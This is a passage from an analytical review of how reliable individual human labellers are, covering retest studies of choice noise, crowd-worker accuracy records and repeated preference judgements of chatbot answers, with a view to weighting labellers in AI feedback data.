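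The retest doesn't show whether some people lapse more than others month after month. The lapse rate's ICC of 0.01 suggests that lapses occur at random, but when Mkrtchian and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two sessions' lapse rates within a single model, the interval ran from −0.65 to 0.68, which rules out very little. The task, a bandit with drifting odds, also offers few obvious choices, which are the best way to separate lapses from low precision.

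Mkrtchian and colleagues also used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices in the second. These parameters predicted the choices better than other participants' parameters did, so they contained lasting information about the person, though some of it came from the learning rates.

### How the fitting method raises reliability

Hierarchical fitting shrinks people's estimates towards the group average. According to Katahira and colleagues, this raises the retest correlation when some people's estimates are much less precise than others'. If every estimate is equally precise, all of them shrink by the same proportion and the correlation stays the same.

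In one of their simulations, people's true values have a standard deviation of 1 and never change. The standard error of the estimates is 0.5 for half the people and 2 for the other half. Taken separately, the two groups would have reliabilities of 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.80 and 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.20. With both groups together, the retest correlation was 0.41 without group information and 0.66 with it.

Hierarchical fitting moved the second group's scores close to the average, where they had little effect on the correlation, but it did not make them any better at distinguishing the group's members. The 0.66 therefore mostly describes the first group. This matters for labelling because the people with imprecise estimates are often the noisy ones. Katahira and colleagues cite an online study in which about 20% of participants showed signs of careless responding, and these participants had significantly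 lower inverse temperatures. A developer who relied on β's reported reliability of 0.66 could badly misjudge the noisy labellers they wanted to identify.

Some researchers fit both sessions in one model, which also estimates the correlation between them. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks and fitted the sessions both jointly and separately. They rated the reliability of their best models' parameters as good to excellent. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' data, the joint model raised the reliability estimates from 0.52 to 0.68 for reward sensitivity and from 0.45 to 0.64 for punishment sensitivity.

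Katahira and colleagues argue that the higher figures measure something different from the lower ones. A correlation estimated inside a joint model describes how well people's true values agree between sessions, with estimation error removed. Like Stango and Zinman's corrected correlation, it is the right figure for deciding whether noise is a trait, but the lower, uncorrected correlation better indicates how well a developer's weights would hold up.

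Taking each person's estimates out of a joint model and then correlating them is riskier. The model uses each session to adjust the estimate for the other, so an estimate that is too high in one session will probably be too high in both. In Katahira and colleagues' simulations, this made people look more stable than they were.

For a fair estimate, researchers should therefore start by fitting the sessions separately. Katahira and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with and without group information, along with the uncertainty of individual estimates. If that uncertainty varies a lot, researchers may need to calculate reliability separately for careful and careless participants. They should also estimate how much the true values changed between sessions, because collecting more choices per session reduces only the estimation error.

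### Practice

Practice can change everyone's precision a lot without changing how people rank much. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 people on a game in which players see a robot and either press a key to repair it or do nothing. They learn which types of robot need repairing from the points won or lost, but the feedback is misleading in 20% of trials. The model has two "sensitivity" parameters, one for rewards and one for punishments. Like β, they multiply the difference between the learned values of pressing and not pressing.

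People made the right choice 85% of the time in the first session and were close to perfect when they returned three days later. Reward and punishment sensitivity both almost tripled between these sessions, then levelled off in further tests on days 14 and 28. Yet people largely kept their rank, with an average rank correlation between sessions of 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity. Zorowitz and colleagues took these correlations from a model that pools the sessions, so they are probably too high.

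Like the doubling in the earlier example, tripling Ana, Ben and Cleo's βs would leave their relative weights unchanged. The ordinary correlation between the two sessions would be 1, but the consistency ICC would be only 0.6, because tripling also spreads people further apart. Katahira and colleagues therefore suggest that the ordinary correlation can be the better measure when only people's relative positions matter. Taking logarithms of β before calculating the ICC also solves the problem.

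Zorowitz and colleagues suspect that people improved so much because they had worked out the game's structure. Each type of robot that needed repairing had a matching type that didn't, so players could find some answers by elimination. Several participants said they had done this.

In a second experiment with 110 new people, the researchers removed the matching pairs and showed 24 types of robot for about ten trials each, instead of eight types for 30 trials each. Accuracy was 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and sensitivity rose much less with practice.

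Practice can also change the ranking if some people discover a shortcut before others. Even when it affects everyone equally, it distorts a developer's comparison of new labellers with experienced ones. If labellers improved as much as these players, someone in their first session could look a third as precise as an equally able colleague who had already done the task. Zorowitz and colleagues recommend an extra practice session before the first measurement.

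### The same people under different conditions

Precision can also change within a single sitting. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025), 70 people chose between two shapes, each of which brought both a win and a loss of up to a pound. Over blocks of 60 trials, the researchers independently varied whether the average outcome stayed the same or shifted every 9 to 15 trials, and whether individual outcomes were scattered narrowly or widely around it.

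Wider scatter in either wins or losses lowered people's inverse temperature (β), while shifts in the average had no significant effect. This is evidence against an explanation from contextual utility theory, that people become less precise whenever values cover a wider range. Pulcu and Browning designed the task so that scatter and shifting averages produced similar ranges, so under that explanation both should have lowered β.

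The fall in β might partly reflect errors in the model. Pulcu and Browning found that people often adjusted their expectations because they mistook random scatter for a real change. The model uses one fixed learning rate for wins and another for losses within each block, so it may have estimated what people had learned less accurately when outcomes were scattered. Those errors would look like choice noise. Either way, a developer who fitted this model would get a lower β even though the people hadn't changed. The analysis compares average levels, so it doesn't show whether people's ranking changed.

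The inverse temperature also depends on how people learn. In *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* (2024), its median was 1.03 when people learned individually and 2.14 when they learned by observation.

To find out whether the ranking carries over, researchers need to test the same people on several tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. In the first, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, with feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always right.

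The absolute noise levels differed greatly between tasks. Eckstein and colleagues report noise as 1/β, which averaged 0.095 in the butterfly task (a β of about 10.5) and 0.33 in the box task (a β of about 3). If one option were worth 0.2 more than the other, a person with a β of 10.5 would choose it 89% of the time, and a person with a β of 3 would choose it 65% of the time. The third task's model uses a different noise parameter, so its values aren't comparable.

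People's relative positions were more stable. Those who were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in another, and noise changed with age in similar ways across the tasks. Learning rates were not consistent in this way. But the agreement in noise was significantly below the maximum that the researchers' methods could have shown, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain all of the differences between tasks. The wide age range also made the participants more varied than a typical group of adult labellers, which makes agreement easier to find.

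Pike and colleagues found the same contrast in a broader set of tasks. Their 548 adults did two slot-machine tasks, chose between gambles, decided whether a reward was worth some mental effort, and judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Parameters that should measure the same thing were mostly unrelated across tasks. The only relationships were among inverse temperatures and similar parameters. These two studies are good evidence that precision has a general component, but neither supports using a person's β from one task as their β in another.

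### Labelling without rewards

Labellers usually compare two answers without learning afterwards which was better. A model of their choices therefore needs no learning rate, which removes the trade-off between α and β. But labelling also lacks the known rewards that set the unit of β in learning tasks, so developers again have to estimate the reward gaps from the labels.

Exploration can also lower β in a bandit task. A person may sensibly pick the option that seems worse to find out whether it is better than expected. The simple model counts that choice as noise, so a curious person can get a lower β than an equally careful person who sticks with what works. This kind of exploration has no counterpart in labelling, because a labeller who deliberately picked the worse answer would learn nothing from it. The stability of β in bandits could therefore partly reflect stable differences in how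 much people explore, which would not help a developer predict labelling errors.

Spicer and colleagues found practice effects in a lottery experiment even though it gave no feedback, so labellers may also become more consistent as they get used to a set of guidelines.

In a bandit task, each outcome changes what people expect, so researchers can't give them exactly the same choice twice and have to infer choice noise through the model. Developers can repeat items instead, which also separates noisy labellers like Eli from consistent dissenters like Dana.

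Mkrtchian and colleagues' results suggest that separating taste from precision matters. Their participants also chose between gambles and sure amounts without feedback, and their aversion to risk and to losses was more stable over the two weeks than their reward and punishment sensitivity in the bandit task. If labellers' tastes are also more stable than their precision, a β that stays low from session to session may well reflect taste.

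## Work records of crowd labellers over months and across jobs

The experiments so far tested people for an hour or two at a time. Crowd labellers can do the same job for weeks or months, and their employers record every answer. These records are the most direct evidence yet on whether an accurate labeller stays accurate, because they come from real labelling work.

### Months on the same job

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were helping to build a large collection of labelled pictures. Some workers described parts of a picture, some wrote questions about a picture and answered them, and some checked other people's questions and answers by voting on whether they were right. The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks in one of these jobs, which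 takes five to seven hours, and compared their accuracy at the start and end of their time on it:

| Job | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

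Hata and colleagues conclude that workers are extremely stable. The group averages are, but reliability weighting depends on how workers rank against each other, so each worker's change has to be compared with the differences between workers. Checkers were very alike, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. On average, two randomly chosen checkers would differ by about 4.3 points, while a single checker's accuracy differed by 3.1 points between the start and the end. A checker's final score was therefore only somewhat closer to their own first score than to another checker's. Question writers varied more, so two of them would differ by about 6.9 points, more than twice the average change in one person.

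From the published standard deviations, we can also estimate the correlation between workers' accuracy at the start and at the end. It was about 0.86 for describing, 0.74 for writing and 0.30 for checking. A few very poor workers probably explain much of the 0.86, since scores that average 97.9% can't have a standard deviation of 12 points unless some are extremely low. Checking, which has the lowest correlation, is the job most like comparing AI outputs. Sampling error and the selection of workers probably both lower its correlation. Everyone needed an approval rating of at least 95%, meaning earlier employers had accepted nearly all their work, and this makes a group more alike.

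The study measures accuracy, not β. Workers received randomly selected pictures, so one person's higher accuracy than others in the same job doesn't come from an easier batch. But question writers could make their job easier or harder by choosing what to ask. "Why" and "when" questions often failed the vote because they can't be answered from a picture alone, so someone who liked asking them would have a consistently lower score without being noisy.

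For checkers, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of three voters, one of whom was the checker. This understates the difference between good and bad work. If the other two voters are each right 86% of the time, someone who clicks at random will match the majority 62% of the time. A consistent dissenter like Dana would also look inaccurate for months.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of effort. Checkers got about 25% faster without becoming less accurate, which looks like the effect of ordinary practice. But about 7% of the people describing pictures, and 2% of the question writers, repeated stock sentences that fit almost any picture. Their sentences were still true, so their accuracy didn't fall.

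### Workers who quit

Workers might be consistent only because they aim for the lowest quality that gets them paid. Hata and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,134 workers, who judged whether short descriptions matched pictures. Each task of 58 judgments contained three attention checks with obvious answers. One check paired the description "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 checks they got right. Half the workers needed a rating of 96% to have their work accepted, and the other half needed 70%. Only some workers in each half could see their rating.

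Ratings averaged between 93% and 95% in all four groups, even among workers who needed only 70% to pass. Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect. This is good evidence that people work to their usual standard of care rather than adjusting it to the pass mark.

The strict threshold did change who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Hata and colleagues interpret this as people leaving a job that requires more accuracy than they naturally have, but luck must have played a large part. The threshold allowed one mistake in 30 checks. A worker of about average accuracy, who gets each check right 94% of the time, makes at least two mistakes in 54% of sets of 30.

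Quitting could also bias the long-term records. The comparison of ratings covered only workers who had done more than five tasks, and the long-term datasets covered only those who had done at least 100. If people whose work got worse tended to leave early, the remaining workers would look more stable than labellers in general.

The attention checks are also so obvious that nearly all mistakes on them should be lapses, and a 6% error rate implies a lapse rate of about 12%. The experiment therefore shows that the threshold didn't change how often people lapsed, but it doesn't show whether they would take more care over hard judgments if more depended on them.

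### Predicting later work from the first five tasks

Hata and colleagues also tried to predict how accurate question writers would be in the last tenth of their work. Their simplest method used each person's average on their first five tasks (70 questions) as the prediction. It was off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points for predicting the group average of 87.8% for everybody.

In Nitsch and colleagues' sharing tasks, by contrast, the group average was a better predictor than an individual's early score. The question writers differed more from one another, which makes an early score more informative about each writer.

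Averaging a worker's first 200 tasks lowered the error only to 3.0 points, so workers' accuracy must have changed somewhat. Much of the change was probably learning at the start, because a curve that allowed for a short learning phase lowered the error to 1.4 points. However, that last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the test included anyone who had done at least 200 tasks. For people who did only slightly more than 200, the first 200 include most of the final tenth. The five-task result doesn't have this problem, but it applies only to people who stayed on the job.

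### Good and bad spells

An average over hundreds of tasks can hide large swings within a day's work. *Predicting Next Label Quality* (Jung, Park and Lease, 2014) studied these swings in workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. It kept 63 workers who had each made at least 20 judgments, and 163 on average. One worker erred more often over time, and another less often.

Their model gives each worker a hidden state x, which shifts a little with every label:

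new x = c + φ × old x + random shock

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Each worker has their own constants c and φ. If φ is near 0, each label is independent of the one before. If φ is positive, right and wrong answers come in runs, and if it is negative, they tend to alternate.

Suppose Ben has a c of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8. Without shocks, his state settles at c/(1 − φ) = 1, and he is right 73% of the time. If a good spell raises his state to 2, he is right 88% of the time, but ten labels later he will be back at about 75%. In this model, a worker's accuracy drifts but returns to a stable personal level. An earlier model by Donmez and colleagues sets c to 0 and φ to 1, so the effects of shocks never wear off. A labeller's early accuracy then becomes a worse guide to their current accuracy with every further label.

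Jung and colleagues fitted their model to each worker's first ten labels and then predicted whether each later label would be correct. For all but seven workers, the model predicted better than the worker's running accuracy on one standard measure, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Leaving out the model's least certain predictions raised its accuracy from 65% to 82%. Doing the same for predictions based on running accuracy didn't help, because running accuracy barely changes once a worker has given many labels.

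These results show that recent labels carry information that a long-run average misses. They don't contradict Hata and colleagues, who averaged over such spells, and they don't show that anyone's long-run level changed. The spells may also come from the order of the items rather than from the workers. If several pages for a difficult search came one after another, even a perfectly steady worker's errors would cluster. A developer could rule this out by shuffling the items.

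### From one job to another

Hata and colleagues compare average accuracy between jobs, but they don't compare the same person's accuracy on each job, so their paper doesn't show whether a worker's accuracy carries over to different work. Their data could have shown this, because 122 of their 815 long-term workers had done at least 100 tasks in more than one job.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, looked at transfer directly. They wanted to choose workers for a new job partly by their history on others, and had to collect their own data because no public dataset recorded both people's histories and their progress in training. In one group, 27 volunteers answered yes-or-no questions about pictures of elephants, clownfish and planes before moving on to petunias. In another, 35 volunteers went from Peruvian lilies,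 red foxes and English marigolds to Lenten roses. The estimated correlations with accuracy on the new flower were:

| New job | Earlier job | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Petunias | Clownfish | 0.69 |
| Petunias | Elephants | 0.65 |
| Petunias | Planes | 0.50 |
| Lenten roses | English marigolds | 0.68 |
| Lenten roses | Peruvian lilies | 0.23 |
| Lenten roses | Red foxes | 0.10 |

Sun and colleagues think the pattern makes sense because recognising marigolds and Lenten roses requires attention to petal shape, whereas people can recognise Peruvian lilies by colour. If the pattern is real, accuracy transfers between jobs that need the same skill and hardly at all between others, even when every job is sorting pictures.

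The figures are weak evidence, though. An algorithm estimated each one by starting at a random value between 0 and 1 and adjusting it in small steps to fit the answers, so they are not correlations between observed scores. The six values average 0.48, almost exactly what they would average if the algorithm had never adjusted them. The measurements also used very few questions. On the first ten petunia questions, workers' scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, and chance alone would produce about 16 if everybody had the same ability.

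Sun and colleagues started with a selection method that tests everyone on the new flower and drops the worse half in each round. Adding the workers' histories raised the accuracy of the people it chose from 77.1% to 78.1% for petunias and from 94.4% to 95.0% for Lenten roses. A perfect choice would have reached 91.4% and 100%. Knowing how people had done on other jobs helped very little, and with only seven or nine people chosen, gains this small could be luck.

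### One labeller, different items

If reliability depends on the skill an item needs, it should vary within a job too. The standard model for combining crowd labels, the Dawid–Skene model from the 1970s, doesn't allow for this. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they answer "no" when the truth is "yes". The table is the same for every item with the same true label, however easy or hard.

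Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, used a neural network to estimate how reliable a given annotator is on a given item. They applied it to judgements by 164 crowd workers on 800 pairs of texts, where the task was to decide whether the second text follows from the first. For each of five annotators, they compared the 15 items with the highest estimated reliability and the 15 with the lowest. One annotator was right on all of the high-reliability items and 40% of the low-reliability ones, and another was right on 87% and 7%.

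Li and colleagues conclude that each annotator's reliability differs considerably between items, but the comparison is partly circular. The model uses the annotator's own label to estimate reliability on each item, and the estimate is low wherever that label differs from the model's inferred answer. Someone who slips at random on one item in five would show much the same pattern, because most of the slips would end up in the lowest 15.

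A fairer test of letting reliability vary between items is whether it helps recover the true labels. On a combined measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect, majority vote scored 91.9, Dawid–Skene scored 92.6 and Li and colleagues' best version scored 93.0. The gain is real but small, and Li and colleagues note that most people found this task easy. Their model did better in simulations where some annotators were experts in a single topic. This shows that the model can detect such differences where they exist, but not how common they are among real workers.

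### Carelessness in surveys

A labeller who doesn't read the items will make mistakes on any job. The lapse rate is therefore more likely to be a general trait than precision on hard judgments, where a nurse might be excellent on medical answers and poor on computer code. Psychologists who study this kind of inattention in surveys call it careless responding or insufficient effort responding. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that researchers have found it in employee surveys, personality questionnaires and even ability tests.

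Researchers detect careless responding through questions with obvious answers, contradictory replies, long runs of the same answer and pages finished too quickly. In the lecture *Your Attention Please! Careless Responding as a Threat to Data Quality*, Bowling (2016) cites estimates that 10 to 12% of students respond carelessly. In a group of police recruits, 53% answered at least some items carelessly. Most people's attention wanders at times, then, and a smaller group seems to make little effort throughout. This fits Dohmen and Jagelka's repeated survey, where they could describe the differences in people's reliability reasonably well with just two types of respondent.

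Careless responding is weakly related to personality. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* cites a study by Maniaci and Rogge in which people who described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and open to experience were less careless. Careless people also describe themselves carelessly, so Bowling and several co-authors asked acquaintances to rate the respondents' personalities instead. In a large American panel, Zamarro and colleagues found correlations of about −0.15 between repeated careless answering and conscientiousness or grit, which amounts to about 2% of the variance.

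There is also some evidence that skipping survey questions is linked to later outcomes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports that, in six long-running surveys of adolescents, those who skipped fewer questions went on to get more education, by 0.11 to 0.33 years for each standard deviation in the share of questions skipped. The link held in four of the six surveys after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and other factors.

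The most relevant result gives less support to a general trait. Among 288 psychology students at an American university, carelessness was stable over time but not across tasks, which falls between a general trait and an artifact of the task. Circumstances also matter. Bowling lists long questionnaires, distractions, indifference and a lack of contact with the researcher as likely causes of carelessness, and *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* reports that people in a months-long study coped with the burden by answering quickly.

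The argument that labellers' inattention is more trait-like than their imprecision is plausible but unproven. Developers can avoid relying on it by including a few items with obvious answers in every job to check for inattention.

### When the job or the workforce changes

Training can also change the quality of people's labels without changing their character. After ten practice questions with the correct answers revealed, Sun and colleagues' volunteers improved from 55% to 79% on petunias and from 65% to 85% on Lenten roses. Selecting the right people raised accuracy far less than training did. The seven petunia labellers whom the full method selected averaged 80%, compared with 79% for the whole group after one round of practice, although the two figures may come from different questions.

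Instructions also affect accuracy. Question writers were 88% accurate, compared with 98% for people describing pictures. Hata and colleagues attribute the difference to a rule that question writers had to use at least four different question words, which pushed them towards ambiguous questions.

Other changes can affect labels by changing who takes the job. Qarout, Checco and colleagues, in *Platform-Related Factors in Repeatability and Reproducibility of Crowdsourcing Tasks*, point out that pay and the employer's reputation affect which workers a job attracts. A different workforce doesn't always produce different labels. Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 descriptions and questions to new voters on the same platform six months later, and the majority decision was the same in 99.3% of cases. But voters accepted most items both times, so much of this agreement would have occurred by chance,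 and a majority vote among three people hides many individual mistakes.

A change in the workforce also affects how a developer should interpret a labeller's score. Suppose Ben gets 80% of his test items right and such scores have an ICC of 0.5, so the best estimate of his accuracy is halfway between his score and the group average. If the workforce averages 70%, that estimate is 75%. If better pay attracts a workforce that averages 90% on the same items, the estimate for someone with Ben's score is 85%. Reliability scores from two platforms are therefore not directly comparable, even when the test is identical.

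## Repeated labels on AI outputs: annotators compared with themselves

Showing a labeller the same pair twice can separate a steady dissenter like Dana from a careless worker, which work records can't do. The reward gap is the same both times, so if the labeller's choice changes but their opinion hasn't, the change comes from choice noise.

For a labeller who picks their favourite of two answers with probability p, the sum used for Eli gives

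self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With a β of 1 and a gap of 1, Ben picks the better answer 73% of the time and makes the same choice both times on 61% of pairs.

Memory raises self-agreement. If Ben remembers his earlier choice on 30% of the pairs and repeats it, his self-agreement rises to 72%, and an analyst would estimate his β at 1.6. Changed opinions lower self-agreement. If Ben remembers nothing but has come to prefer the other answer on one pair in ten, his self-agreement falls to 59%. The same change lowers a careful labeller's self-agreement more. Someone with no noise would drop from 100% to 90%, so changed opinions make labellers look more alike in their noise than they are.

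Annotators may remember their first choice if the second showing comes soon after, and their opinions may have changed if it comes much later. A third showing helps separate changed opinions from slips, because people who changed their minds should stick with the new choice, while people who slipped will usually go back to the old one.

### Near-identical prompts in two datasets

Few feedback datasets repeat items on purpose, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two for accidental repeats (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Their argument starts from Philip Converse's 1964 report that people asked the same political survey question months apart often gave essentially random answers, as if they had no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many preference labels are similar.

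One dataset was PRISM, in which people chat with language models and score the answers. The other was PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matched prompts with similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more.

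| | Matched pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the last column that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator, not confined to a few unreliable people. They add that it persists among annotators who pass attention checks.

The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the 683 pairs. In an earlier draft, the researchers found an inconsistency in only 27% of PRISM annotators, which would make the median zero. The 56% almost certainly comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM users score several models' answers to each prompt, so a pool matched only on prompts would consist largely of different answers to the same question, which should get different scores. The inconsistency rate in this pool also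 stayed at 54 to 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If the pairs were near-repeats, the rate should have fallen as the prompts became more similar.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs from the smaller pool, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. These 44 are true repeats of the text. In one case, a person said "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", opinions formed on the spot from whatever stands out. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this is weak evidence for the theory because they used the type of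 content to decide the category.

The 44 cases don't give a rate of inconsistency, because the analysis left out identical repeats that received similar scores. Some of the score changes may also have been justified, since a plain greeting could deserve a lower score when it appears beside a better one from another model.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful. For example, one prompt asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. The 240 inconsistencies include 106 cases where annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

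The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Differences that large occurred in 5% of cases for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, and in 24% for two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor. One annotator scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average scores for them were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the judgement of the group as a whole. An annotator who reacts to alarming words might give the same two scores again the next day, in which case the difference is not choice noise.

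The claim that the inconsistencies don't come mainly from a small group of annotators is better supported. About 91% of PluriHarms annotators were inconsistent on at least one of roughly seven pairs. If everyone had the same 36% chance of being inconsistent on each pair, about 95% would be. But this doesn't show that all annotators are equally noisy, and seven pairs per person are far too few to rank them.

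### Inconsistency across topics

Ghafouri and colleagues also used another measure to look for lasting differences between people. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in this ratio, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that developers could predict in advance.

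That conclusion conflates stability with predictability, but a quality can be stable even if a person's age or politics don't predict it. In the researchers' model, the ratio has a variance of 0.008 between annotators, 0.036 between themes, and 0.026 for everything else. If we set aside the differences between themes, which shift everyone's ratio, the ICC from one theme to another is 0.008/0.034, or 0.24. An annotator's ratio on one theme therefore predicts their ratio on another poorly. But each annotator appears in about 23 themes, and an average over that many would have an ICC of nearly 0.9. By this measure, some people seem to be more inconsistent than others across a wide range of topics.

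It is doubtful that the measure captures noise. It never compares two scores for the same item, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones would get a high ratio. Annotators with high ratios also tended to give lower harm scores overall (correlation −0.65), which suggests that the ratio partly reflects how strict people are. One prompt can also belong to several themes, so some scores count more than once, which inflates the ICC.

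### Ten people after three days

A smaller study has true repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like chatbots to use stored information about them. Its 87 participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, the same model had written one answer with access to the person's details and the other without. Ten participants came back three days later and judged identical pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

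| First choice | Pairs | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 46 | 74% |
| All | 75 | 68% |

If every pair was equally hard for every person, 68% self-agreement means people picked their favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the logit rule, β times the reward gap is then about 1.4.

The 80% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which they never are. People would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, but then they would pick their favourite only 68% of the time on average. Every other mixture of difficulty gives an average between 68% and 80%, so 80% is the upper limit.

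The scale complicates this, because participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 pairs had received a preference the first time, so a tie the second time counted as disagreement. In the full dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, people would have repeated their original preference in 83% of the remaining pairs, and the equal-difficulty estimate of p would rise to 0.91. The 95% interval for self-agreement is also wide, running from about 57% to 79% even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent.

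So these annotators probably went against their own preference between a tenth and a third of the time. For comparison, participants in Spicer and colleagues' lottery experiment repeated 81% of their choices.

The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the direction the logit rule predicts, but with so few pairs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The researchers took it seriously enough to test their reward model only on strong preferences. This dealt with noise by leaving out close pairs rather than giving noisy people less weight. They couldn't have calculated such weights from these repeats, because each person judged only seven or eight pairs twice.

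### Why some judgements repeat better than others

Other recent studies of AI and text found higher consistency, but with different kinds of judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each person rated three pairs a second time, with the two answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. In the 24 repeats, people gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score changed by more than one point.

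Annotators agreed with one another much less than they agreed with themselves. On meaning, Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators repeated their own judgements most often on meaning but also agreed with one another least on it, although 24 repeats are too few to rank the three kinds of judgement. They seem to have applied steady personal standards. A developer who measured their reliability by agreement with the majority would have mistaken much of their consistent differences for noise.

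In *From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026), experts divided 100 points among the sections of a research paper according to how much each section contributed, and did this twice for 50 papers. The average rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.89, and the same section came first both times in 74% of papers. The exact points were less stable, and about 13 of every 100 moved from one section to another.

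The raw percentages in these studies aren't comparable. Someone who guesses will repeat a choice between two answers half the time, but will repeat a rating from 1 to 5 only a fifth of the time if they use all five ratings equally. A rough correction, which sets guessing at 0 and perfect repetition at 1, makes the difference between the studies clearer. The preference study scores 0.36 and the similarity study scores 0.58 to 0.74.

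The type of judgement is part of the explanation. The annotators who rated similarity were answering a nearly factual question, and they had worked examples and a description of each point on the scale. The experts received written instructions to give more points to new methods and results than to background. People in the preference study only chose which chatbot answer they would rather receive, so they had to decide for themselves how much length, tone or personal detail mattered, and they may have decided differently three days later.

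An expert's consistency also depends on how close the options are. Most experts will put a paper's methods above its conclusion every time, which keeps the rank correlation high. But the methods and the experiments may be nearly tied, and then a small shift in points changes which comes first. The example in the experts' instructions gave these two sections 36 and 34 points.

Timing probably widened the range further. The similarity annotators did both rounds in about an hour, so some repeats came about ten minutes after the original, when people could still remember their rating. In the preference study, the repeats came three days later, which gave annotators more time to forget.

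There is little evidence because researchers rarely collect repeated labels from the same person. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on how well human judges agree with themselves. They cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who have studied how people relabel hate speech and found that language-processing studies often omit such data. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how well language models agree with themselves instead. When the open model Qwen3-32B judged which of two chatbots had done better, it gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61% of conversations. This means that agreement between pairs of runs averaged at most 74%, not far above the 68% for people. So replacing human labellers with a model doesn't automatically remove choice noise.

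### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Estimating β from self-agreement requires knowing the reward gaps between options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports an experiment where these gaps are known, because the researchers told participants what the reward was. The experiment is an early attempt to measure β separately for different kinds of feedback.

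Seven users moved a dot across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour was worth a stated number of points. For each of five scoring schemes, they steered the dot themselves five times (demonstrations) and chose the better of two finished routes five times (comparisons). The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the dot move six times a second and keep sliding if the user did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit.

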